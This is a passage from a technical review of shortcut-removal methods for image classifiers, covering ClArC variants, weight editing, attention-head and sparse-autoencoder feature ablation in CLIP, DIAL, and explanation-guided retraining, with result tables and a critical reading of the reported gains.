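P-ClArC assumes that images without the shortcut all have about the same activation along $v$, so the projection barely changes them. Bareeva and colleagues checked this assumption in two ResNet-18 networks and found it false in both. They had trained the first network to answer "class 1" whenever the picture contained a green box. Ordinary birds of class 1 also had high activations along the green-box direction, and removing it pushed them towards the other class. In the second network, pale skin and white patches of skin, which could matter for a diagnosis, also activated the direction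 for light reflections.

Their remedy, *Reactive ClArC*, runs the network once, checks a condition, and applies the projection in a second pass only if the condition holds. They tested three versions:

- the network predicts a class that the shortcut is associated with
- a separate classifier detects the shortcut in the image
- both of these are true

If several shortcuts are present, the method removes them together. With their directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the step becomes

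$$h(a) = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top (a - z),$$

where the inverse prevents double counting when the directions overlap.

The main test used images of skin lesions and three shortcuts that occur naturally in the dataset: coloured patches, skin-marker ink and reflections. Bareeva and colleagues measured accuracy on images without these shortcuts and on a second test set in which they added a reflection to every image.

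| Network | Test images | No repair | P-ClArC | Reactive, class condition | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Without shortcuts | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | Without shortcuts | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | Reflection added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Without shortcuts | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
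| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

On clean images, P-ClArC reduced the EfficientNet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that assigned every lesion to the most common type would get about the same score, averaged over the classes. The last column of the worked example shows the same kind of failure, where a shift along a single direction gives every image the same label.

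Reactive ClArC prevents nearly all of this damage, partly because it applies the repair less often. With both conditions, the VGG16 kept its accuracy on clean images but recovered only 7 points on images with a reflection, compared with 37 for plain P-ClArC. The detector sometimes misses a shortcut, and requiring two conditions makes it more likely that an image with a shortcut goes without the repair.

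The synthetic birds show the same thing more clearly. In the green-box experiment, using both conditions raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 1.2 points. The VGG16's accuracy stayed at 98.8% on clean pictures and 27.3% on pictures with the box. Plain P-ClArC lowered the VGG16's accuracy on pictures with the box to 0%, so the projection itself did not help in this network, whatever triggered it.

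Even when the condition is accurate, the projection can remove core features from the images it alters. Whether there is a better direction to remove depends on how the network represents core and shortcut features.

### Whether shortcut and core features are separable

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, studied this on Waterbirds under favorable conditions, since they knew the background of every training image and had an outline of every bird. They kept three pretrained networks fixed and trained only linear classifiers on the activations. The networks were two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a RegNetY, and a vision transformer, DINOv2.

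They first measured how strongly each individual neuron responded to the pixels of the bird and to those of the background, and kept only the neurons that responded more strongly to the bird. This helped the ResNet-50, but it still performed far below the limit set by its activations, which they estimated by training classifiers on test-set images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds.

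Next they trained a linear autoencoder to divide the activations $a$ into three parts. The core part $a_y$ has to predict the bird $y$, the background part $a_c$ has to predict the background $c$, and a third part holds whatever else is necessary to reconstruct the activations as $\hat a$. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat a - a\rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(a_y, a_c).$$

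The first two terms are prediction errors, the third is the reconstruction error, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the core and background parts. Darbinyan and colleagues repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally common. Otherwise, the HSIC term would make little sense, because bird and background are correlated in the original training set.

| Input to the linear classifier (ResNet-50) | Worst-group accuracy |
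|---|---|
| All 2,048 activations | 60.2% |
| The 100 neurons that most favour the bird | 67.7% |
| Core part of the autoencoder | 78.7% |
| First 20 principal components of the core part | 81.7% |
| All activations, with training on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

A linear transformation recovered almost the whole gap, so the network represents the bird in a way that is largely separable from the background. Darbinyan and colleagues describe the features as entangled, which is true at the level of single neurons. The difficulty is finding the right directions. The background probably occupies more than one, since it includes oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest, so removing a single CAV would probably leave some of it behind.

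Some of the improvement in the table may not come from separating the features. A classifier trained on all three parts of the autoencoder together also beat the original activations by 6 points, although those parts should contain the same information as the activations. Darbinyan and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder happened to lose some background information during reconstruction.

The three networks differed in how far individual neurons specialised. Choosing neurons helped in both the RegNetY and the ResNet-50. To check that the neurons themselves mattered, Darbinyan and colleagues applied a random rotation, which preserves all information but mixes the neurons. Choosing coordinates after the rotation worked much worse in both networks. In DINOv2, a transformer, choosing neurons lowered accuracy even without a rotation, while the autoencoder's core part still helped. DINOv2 thus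 seems to spread information about the background over many neurons. The comparison can't show that the architecture is responsible, because DINOv2 was also trained without labels, unlike the two convolutional networks.

### Editing the weights of one layer

A projection followed by a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ has the same effect as changing the matrix to $W - (Wv)v^\top$ and adjusting the constant. This is a *rank-one* edit, meaning the change is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use a different rank-one edit, which they compute from a picture with the shortcut and a cleaned copy of the same picture.

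They treat a layer as a memory that maps each input vector, or *key*, to an output vector, or *value*. The picture with the shortcut supplies a key $k^*$, and the cleaned copy supplies the value $v^*$ that the layer ought to produce. The edit has the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top,$$

where the columns of $K$ are keys from the training data, and the method chooses the vector $\Lambda$ so that the output for $k^*$ comes as close as possible to $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$. If that number is zero, the layer treats $k$ exactly as before. The matrix $C$ thus takes account of what other images look like, which P-ClArC's projection does not.

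Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of edit is safer for removing shortcuts than for teaching a network something new. The network already produces the right output for the cleaned picture, so the edit only has to redirect the shortcut to that output. They also argue that the edit preserves what the network had learned, because the network saw the shortcut during training and the shortcut's key therefore lies within the span of the training keys. This second argument is weaker, because $C$ is invertible only if the training keys span the whole space, in which case every possible key lies within the span. Even then, $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$ can be nonzero for other keys, so the edit can still affect them.

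Earlier work usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues edited the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time and found that the results varied considerably, so they select the layer for each case:

1. Change the input gradually from the picture with the shortcut, $\tilde x$, to the cleaned copy, $x$.
2. At each layer, add up how much every activation contributes to the resulting change in the network's output.
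3. Combine these contributions with the direction of the edit, $C^{-1}k^*$, and compute the size of the result.
4. Edit the layer with the largest value.

The contributions in the second step add up to the same total, $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$, at every layer. For example, if cleaning the picture raises the correct class's score from 0.2 to 0.9, they add up to 0.7 at every layer. This puts the layers on a common scale, and the third step estimates how much an edit at each layer would reduce the error. The estimate holds only for small edits, so the layer it suggests may not be the best one.

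Yang and colleagues report that the method can work with a single cleaned image, which would take far less work than collecting two sets of images for a CAV. Their tests covered both deliberately planted triggers and ordinary shortcuts, and included skin lesion images from ISIC. A cleaned copy is easy to make when the shortcut is a watermark or a patch beside a lesion. When the shortcut is the background, someone has to cut out the object and place it in a new scene. For a property such as the gender of a face, it may be unclear what a cleaned copy would look like.

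## Switching off features inside the model

*Ablation* sets the output of a part of the model to zero, or to a neutral value, while the model runs, without changing the weights. It acts on parts that are already separate, such as the attention heads of a transformer or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whereas projecting out a direction requires estimating that direction first.

Most of these experiments use CLIP as a *zero-shot* classifier, without training it for the task. CLIP turns the image and a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into vectors, and predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Its errors on Waterbirds therefore come from associations in the captioned web images it was trained on, not from the skewed Waterbirds training set. Its baseline accuracy can differ a lot from that of a network trained on Waterbirds.

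### Attention heads that respond to location

Attention is the operation that moves information between the tokens of a transformer. Each attention layer has several *heads*, which do this in parallel, and every layer adds its output to a running total. CLIP's image vector $M(x)$ is therefore a sum. If $c_{l,h}(x)$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $t$ is the vector of a class description, then

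$$M(x) = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(x) + \text{the rest}, \qquad t\cdot M(x) = \sum_{l,h} t\cdot c_{l,h}(x) + \text{the rest}.$$

If a head adds 0.3 to the "waterbird" score and 0.1 to the "landbird" score, removing its contribution lowers the "waterbird" score by 0.2 relative to the "landbird" score.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to find and remove the heads that respond to the background:

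1. Collect a head's contributions to the vectors of many images.
2. From 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT, pick the one whose vector accounts for most of the variation in these contributions.
3. Subtract that part of the variation and repeat, which gives a list of descriptions for the head.
4. Read the list and name the head's role.
5. Replace the contribution of every location head by its average over a set of images.

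Replacing the contributions of all but the last four attention layers with averages barely changed CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, so only those four layers needed to be examined. In the ViT-L model, they have 64 heads in total. The list of text descriptions for one head included "Urban park greenery" and "Urban subway station". Other heads responded to colours, shapes or the number of objects, and some had no clear role.

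The method uses no labelled images, but it requires a person who knows that the background is the shortcut and can recognise it in the lists. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were as follows.

| Heads ablated | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

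In ViT-L, removing the location heads gained 25 points, while removing random heads gained 10 in the best of five trials. In ViT-B, the best random trial achieved more than half of the improvement. Removing the location heads still beat this demanding control by 5 to 15 points, so knowing their role did help. But some heads seem to harm CLIP's performance whatever they represent. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads of a ViT-B model one at a time and found that removing a single head could raise average recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%.

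The ablation also leaves some background information in place, because it replaces only what a location head adds directly to the final vector. Later layers still receive the head's original output and may pass the information on.

Reading the lists takes work, and they can be inconclusive. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, therefore choose the heads automatically. Among images whose background conflicts with the class, they compare each head's importance on those CLIP gets wrong with its importance on those CLIP gets right. They treat heads that matter more for the errors as spurious and replace each one's output with its average. They treat heads that matter more for the correct answers as core and strengthen them along directions computed from GPT-4o's descriptions of the classes. The comparison uses group labels, though in one variant CLIP predicts these labels.

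Yeo and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods that need no training. That figure is for ablation and strengthening together, and the strengthening may bring the shortcut back. The paper's example of the differences GPT-4o lists between waterbirds and landbirds is "water background" and "land background".

### What the dictionary leaves out

Ablating SAE features is more selective than ablating a whole head, which may carry useful information along with the background. To ablate these features, researchers follow the steps that Stevens and colleagues used to test features: encode the activations, set the values of the chosen features to zero, decode, and run the remaining layers.

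Stevens and colleagues added the reconstruction error $a - \hat a$ back after each edit, but a repair can also discard it. If $F$ is the set of ablated features, with amounts $f_j$ and directions $v_j$, the two options are

$$a'_{\text{keep}} = a - \sum_{j\in F} f_j v_j, \qquad a'_{\text{discard}} = \hat a - \sum_{j\in F} f_j v_j .$$

Suppose the activations are (3, 3), where the first number represents the bird and the second the water, and the SAE reconstructs them as (2.7, 2.5), leaving an error of (0.3, 0.5). Ablating the water feature and discarding the error gives (2.7, 0), which removes all of the water signal but also a tenth of the bird signal. Keeping the error gives (3, 0.5), which preserves the bird signal but also a sixth of the water signal.

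The dictionary reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and the part it misses is called the reconstruction error. If a repair adds this error back after ablating the shortcut features, any part of the shortcut that the dictionary failed to capture stays in the activations. Discarding the error changes the activations for every image, even if no feature is ablated, so a fair test also has to report the model's accuracy when it uses the reconstruction with no features ablated.

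### Suppressing SAE features in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested ablation in every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32 model. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the activations after each of its 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. They used ImageNet to train most of the SAEs, and Waterbirds or CelebA to train a few.

To choose the features, they split the training images into a set $D_A$ with the shortcut and a set $D_{\bar A}$ without it. They then selected every feature whose average activation is higher on $D_A$ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

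$$F = \Big\{\, j \;:\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_A} f_j(x) \;>\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_{\bar A}} f_j(x) + \tau \,\Big\}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5, a feature that averages 1.2 on pictures with water and 0.3 on pictures with land goes into $F$. One that averages 0.6 and 0.3 stays active.

They tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 on the validation set. Under a strict rule, they chose the threshold that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they favoured accuracy on the worst group and allowed the other groups to lose up to 4%.

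Selecting the features requires shortcut labels for the training images, and choosing the threshold requires group labels for the validation images. Nobody has to interpret the features. Joseph and colleagues looked at the images that most activated the selected features and found blond hair or land and water backgrounds, as expected, but this check did not affect the repair.

The table gives the best layer for each method. On CelebA the task is to recognise gender, with blond hair as the shortcut.

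| Ablation | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.43% | 68.81% | 77.78% | 92.78% |
| SAE features, strict rule | 24.61% | 68.99% | 81.11% | 93.61% |
| SAE features, relaxed rule | 36.60% | 70.07% | 86.67% | 94.72% |
| Random SAE features | 22.59% | 68.83% | 78.89% | 92.92% |
| Neurons, strict rule | 22.43% | 68.81% | 78.89% | 92.78% |
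| Neurons, relaxed rule | 22.43% | 68.81% | 80.56% | 93.47% |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The Waterbirds percentages correspond to 144 and 158 correct answers on the 642 images of a waterbird group, a difference of 14 images. The CelebA percentages correspond to 140 and 146 correct answers on 180 images, a difference of six. These are also the best results from 36 combinations of layer and SAE on Waterbirds and 58 on CelebA, so chance could account for part of the gains.

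The relaxed rule did much better, with 91 more waterbirds and 16 more faces classified correctly. The paper gives no accuracies for the other groups, but the overall figures suggest that those groups lost little accuracy. If the Waterbirds figure is ordinary accuracy over all 5,794 test images, the other three groups lost about 18 correct answers between them. The CelebA figures fit a balanced test set of 720 faces, in which the other groups lost about two correct answers. These are net losses, so one group might have lost more while another gained.

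Switching off random SAE features had almost no effect, which shows that the selected features matter. This control was cleaner than the one for attention heads. The small effect of random features also suggests that Joseph and colleagues kept the reconstruction error, although they don't say so. One family of their SAEs misses 17% to 32% of the variance in the activations, and discarding that much would probably have changed some answers even when the features switched off were harmless.

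The neuron control is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, its results are identical to the baseline in all 12 layers under both rules, so the search probably found no set of neurons worth removing. Joseph and colleagues attribute this to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and the images that most activated the neurons support that explanation. On CelebA, removing neurons produced about a third of the improvement that removing SAE features did under both rules.

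### Why the gains on Waterbirds were small

Like a pattern-CAV, the selection rule compares averages, so it can also mix in the class. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land. A feature for webbed feet or a duck's bill would therefore be more active on the water pictures, and the rule could select it as part of the background. In CelebA's training set, 94% of the blond people are women, so a feature that helps to recognise women could be mistaken for a feature for blond hair. Comparing images within one class would avoid this, but Joseph and colleagues did not do so.

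The threshold search offers some protection against removing core features, because doing so would reduce accuracy on the validation set. That may be why the strict rule left the Waterbirds results exactly at the baseline in six of the 12 layers.

The formula also works in only one direction. With water as the shortcut, it finds features that respond to water and ignores those that respond to forests. The worst group is probably waterbirds on land, where the forest may push CLIP towards "landbird".

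The best layer depended on the shortcut. For Waterbirds it was layer 2 under the strict rule and layer 5 under the relaxed rule, with gains of at least 5 points in layers 3 to 7 and almost none after layer 8. For CelebA, the best layers were 7 to 9. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easiest to separate early, before they mix with others, and that localised ones such as hair colour are easier to separate later. Two shortcuts are not enough to test this, especially since the results for several neighbouring layers on CelebA differ by only a few faces.

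An SAE trained on the task's own images did no better than one trained on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, the best such SAE reached 30.2% under the relaxed rule, compared with 36.6% for the ImageNet SAE, probably because Waterbirds has so few images.

### Text written on the picture

CLIP also recognizes written words, so it can be fooled by a *typographic attack*, in which writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else makes CLIP label it "tiger". The selection rule suits this problem well because researchers can produce the two sets of images automatically by adding text to ordinary pictures. Both sets then have the same classes in the same proportions, which removes the main weakness of the Waterbirds experiment.

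Joseph and colleagues did this with pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. They selected features in the last layer, then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one, to catch text features that the threshold had missed. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. They compared ablation with Defense-Prefix, a method that trains an extra token and inserts it before the class name.

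| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE ablation | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The column headings name three test sets of attacked images. Ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. Ablation alone beat the previous best defence on only one of the three sets, by one point, despite the paper's claim to beat that defence. Combining the methods gave the best result on the third set and tied for the best on the other two. Ablation alone gained 25 points on the third set, much more than the same approach ever gained on Waterbirds.

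### Removing the whole subspace: DIAL

Ablating a feature removes only the amount that the SAE assigned to it. Suppose an image has 2 units of a "water" feature with direction (0, 1) and 1 unit of a "lakeshore" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.6, 2.8). If only "water" is selected, ablating it leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still contains some of the background. Projecting out the direction (0, 1) leaves (0.6, 0), because it also removes the part of "lakeshore" that points the same way. Projection therefore removes more of the background, but it would also remove part of a "duck" feature if that feature had the direction (0.6, 0.8).

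*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method built around this projection. It works on CLIP's final image vectors and needs only the names of the shortcut's values, such as "male" and "female", rather than labelled images.

1. Use CLIP itself to sort the images into those that match the name and those that don't.
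2. Score each SAE feature by the difference in its average activation between the two sets, times the cosine similarity between its direction and the vector of the name.
3. Keep the highest-scoring features until they account for a fraction $\alpha$ of the total score, and discard those that point away from the rest.
4. Find perpendicular directions that span the remaining features and make them the columns of a matrix $Q$.
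5. Subtract a fraction $\lambda$ of the part of the reconstructed vector that lies in this subspace:

$$\hat a' = \hat a - \lambda\, QQ^\top \hat a .$$

DIAL applies the last step only to suspicious images. An image is suspicious if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to that of the class CLIP predicts, or if CLIP's predictions for its nearest neighbours differ from its prediction for the image. A search picks the settings that make the corrected vectors about equally similar to "male" and "female". The search requires no labels, but its ranges vary by dataset, which leaves some room for manual tuning.

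DIAL+, a variant for unknown shortcuts, ablates each feature in turn and records which ones change CLIP's prediction. It then removes the features that change it most often in suspicious images. This rule does not distinguish shortcuts from core features that predictions for those images depend on.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in brackets. On CelebA the task here is hair colour and the shortcut is gender.

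| Dataset and model | No repair | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% (68.5%) | 52.8% (71.9%) | 42.3% (68.5%) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% (83.7%) | 68.7% (82.6%) | 69.2% (82.3%) |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% (84.3%) | 83.5% (85.5%) | 83.4% (85.3%) |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% (81.2%) | 85.2% (86.9%) | 85.2% (86.5%) |
| Satellite images (FMOW), ViT-L/14 | 18.1% (26.0%) | 19.9% (26.1%) | 19.2% (26.2%) |
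| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2% (70.2%) | 68.4% (70.7%) | 65.5% (68.9%) |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8% (61.8%) | 48.3% (61.1%) | 48.3% (61.1%) |

The improvements on ISIC and on Waterbirds with the larger model are large, and overall accuracy never fell by more than about 1.5 points. The COVID-19 result means little because 44.8% and 48.3% correspond to 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, a difference of one answer.

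On Waterbirds with the smaller model, all six specialised methods in the comparison beat DIAL. One of them, Ideal Words, reached 60.3% by averaging text descriptions that pair each class with each background. It requires the same knowledge as DIAL but no SAE. DIAL+ gained less than a point with the smaller model, so it apparently failed to find the background. With the larger model, only a method that used shortcut labels for every image did better than DIAL+, at 78.8%.

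Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Projection worked much better than setting the same features to zero. Restricting projection to suspicious images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 from 51.6% to 69.2%. Bareeva and colleagues found a similar benefit from projecting only when a condition holds. Comparing features with the vector of the name made almost no difference. Scoring features by the difference in activation alone, which is essentially Joseph and colleagues' rule, gave 68.9%, compared with 68.7% for both criteria together.

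DIAL's results on Waterbirds depended heavily on how accurate the SAE's reconstruction was, because DIAL's formula starts from the reconstruction $\hat a$ and so discards the SAE's error. With the least accurate of three SAEs, worst-group accuracy was 41.5% and overall accuracy fell to 72.0%, almost 12 points below the unrepaired model. With the most accurate SAE, worst-group accuracy was 68.5% and overall accuracy was 82.0%. On CelebA, the choice of SAE changed worst-group accuracy by less than half a point.

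### Zeroing concept coefficients

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, replace the SAE with a much smaller dictionary. They find 50 perpendicular directions that capture most of the variation in CLIP's image vectors, as principal component analysis does, and then rotate them with a procedure called Varimax. It looks for the rotation that gives each image large coefficients on a few directions and small ones on the rest, which tends to make the directions easier to interpret. Each image vector is then approximately

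$$a \approx \sum_{j=1}^{50} \alpha_j C_j ,$$

and the repair sets $\alpha_j = 0$ for every shortcut concept $C_j$. Because the directions are perpendicular, zeroing a coefficient and projecting out the direction have the same effect, so the "lakeshore" problem does not arise between concepts.

Shortcut concepts on Waterbirds were chosen by writing descriptions that combine various birds with various backgrounds, then ranking the descriptions by how well they match each concept. If the top descriptions share a background but name different birds, the concept counts as a shortcut. This method doesn't need image labels or a person to read the concepts, but somebody has to know in advance that backgrounds are the problem.

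They also measured the effect of reconstruction alone, which DIAL's main results lack.

| Dataset and measure | Original CLIP | Reconstruction from 50 concepts | Shortcut concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
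| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.2% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the concepts, and average accuracy also rises. On CelebA, where the shortcut here is eyeglasses, most of the tiny gain in worst-group accuracy had already appeared in the reconstruction, before any concepts were removed.

iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs of 182 kinds of animal, and the shortcut is the camera's location. Accuracy tripled, but macro-recall, the average share of each class that the model recognises, was only 0.6%. A model that gave the same answer for every picture would score 1/182, or 0.55%. The higher accuracy may therefore mean only that CLIP now chooses a common class more often.

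The gains on Waterbirds are hard to compare across papers because the baselines differ here too. For a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP before any repair, Joseph and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%, Zhao and colleagues report 38.1%, and Yalavarthi and colleagues report 41.4%. They may have used versions of CLIP trained on different data or worded the class descriptions differently.

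## Retraining guided by explanations

Projection and ablation don't change a network's trained weights, so the network can't learn to rely more on the core feature once the shortcut is gone. Other methods train the network further, using an explanation to decide what to correct. The explanation can be a map of irrelevant pixels, a shortcut direction, or an edited image that changes the network's prediction.

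### Penalising reliance on marked pixels

The oldest of these methods requires a person to mark the pixels that should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measure a network's reliance on a pixel by the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes. Set $A_{nd} = 1$ if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. The training loss is then

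$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}},$$

plus an ordinary penalty on large weights. A gradient of 3 at a marked pixel adds $9\lambda$ to the loss, and the same gradient at an unmarked pixel adds nothing. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones because even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

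Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, has a small grey square in a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

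Marking every image may be unnecessary. In one set of tiny artificial pictures, two rules worked equally well, and the network always learned the one based on the corners. Marking the corners in about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the set, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked pictures were enough when every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also propose a version for cases where nobody knows which pixels to mark. They train one network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients, and train a second network to avoid relying on them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. An expert still has to choose between the networks, because the procedure would push a network away from a core feature as easily as from a shortcut.

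### Penalising a shortcut direction

Marking pixels doesn't work for a shortcut such as brightness, which affects the whole image. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced, replaces the marked pixels with a concept activation vector $v$. If $s(a)$ is the class score that the later layers compute from the activations $a$, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a s(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

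The product inside the brackets is the rate at which the score changes as the amount of the shortcut increases. For the earlier score, bird + 2·background, the gradient is (1, 2). With the true background direction, (0, 1), the product is 2 and the penalty is 4. Further training can lower the penalty by reducing the weight on the background. The layers up to $a$ stay fixed because the shortcut's direction could otherwise change during training.

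Further training can also correct the worst failure of projection. With the inaccurate direction (0.6, 0.8), projection left the weights (−0.32, 0.24), which misclassified all four groups of birds. RR-ClArC would also push the weights towards a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), but the ordinary loss would favour a positive multiple, which classifies all four groups correctly.

RR-ClArC can correct a single class because each class has its own score and therefore its own gradient. Dreyer and colleagues write the penalty for several classes as

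$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a[\,m\cdot s(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $s(a)$ now contains all the class scores and $m$ selects among them. Suppose a timestamp raises the score for "tench", a fish, by 4 and the score for "digital clock" by 3. If $m$ is 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class, the penalty is 16 and depends only on the "tench" score. Projection removes the timestamp from the activations that both scores use, so it can't make this distinction.

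Dreyer and colleagues tested this by adding timestamps to half of the tench pictures in ImageNet. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes that legitimately use similar features, such as "digital clock". RR-ClArC preserved accuracy on those classes when it targeted only "tench", but not when it targeted every class. To target every class, the researchers set each entry of $m$ to 1 or −1 at random for each image, which worked better than setting every entry to 1. This may be because, when every entry is 1, a shortcut that raises one score by 3 and lowers another by 3 incurs no penalty.

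The table gives a VGG16's accuracy after ten passes through the training data, first on images with the shortcut and then, in brackets, on clean images. The ISIC shortcut is a nearly invisible message in the pixel values. On CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and the network uses a shirt collar as evidence against blond hair.

| Repair | Bone age, brightness | ISIC, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
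|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% (78.8%) | 34.9% (76.2%) | 43.5% (68.7%) | 82.8% (93.7%) |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 49.8% (78.8%) | 42.8% (76.7%) | 49.6% (68.6%) | 91.2% (93.7%) |
| P-ClArC | 77.4% (78.9%) | 49.0% (75.1%) | 62.6% (68.3%) | 60.8% (56.6%) |
| A-ClArC | 69.0% (77.8%) | 49.5% (75.2%) | 60.9% (67.7%) | 90.4% (93.0%) |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7% (78.8%) | 57.0% (74.3%) | 62.6% (68.5%) | 92.6% (93.6%) |

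Penalising pixels did not help with the brightness shortcut, where the mask has to cover the entire image. RR-ClArC had the best or joint-best accuracy on images with the shortcut in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. However, it could reduce accuracy on clean images more than the VGG16 results suggest. An EfficientNet lost 5.5 points on clean ISIC images and 4.6 on clean CelebA images. Using the difference of averages as the direction worked better than using the weights of a linear classifier, as it had in the tests of alignment.

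RR-ClArC increased VGG16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for Right for the Right Reasons, which has to trace gradients all the way back to the pixels.

### Generating the missing counterexamples

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) creates more counterexamples to the shortcut, whereas a penalty only discourages the network from using it. A *counterfactual* is a copy of an image, edited as little as possible to change the network's prediction.

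In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed the method for ovarian follicles. Their heat maps did not highlight the cell layers that define a follicle's stage of growth, but did not show what the network used instead. The counterfactuals made follicles larger or smaller, which revealed size as the shortcut. The counterfactuals came from a separate classifier trained on masked images of the follicles, so they did not explain exactly the same network as the heat maps.

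CFKD works as follows:

1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its label.
2. Edit the image with a generative model until the network predicts the chosen class. The 2023 version continues until the network is 80% confident.
3. Show the original and the edited copy to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the copy to the training data with the original label.
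5. Retrain the network on the enlarged dataset and repeat.

CFKD can also add copies whose true class did change, labeled with the new class. The generative model is necessary because changing pixels directly can flip a prediction without visibly changing the image. The 80% target is a compromise, because training on images at the boundary between two classes would barely change the network, while heavier editing could make the copies no longer resemble the originals.

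Suppose a network uses gender to predict hair colour. The generator may change the network's answer for a blond woman to "not blond" by making the face look male and leaving the hair alone. The teacher labels the edited image "blond" because the hair is still blond. The training data then gains an example of a blond man, the rarest group in CelebA.

CFKD works even if the training data contain no blond men, whereas methods that reweight groups need at least a few images from each group. If hair and gender are perfectly correlated, the data also don't show which of them defines the class. CFKD can create the missing images because changing the shortcut is enough to flip the network's answer, and the teacher identifies which feature defines the class.

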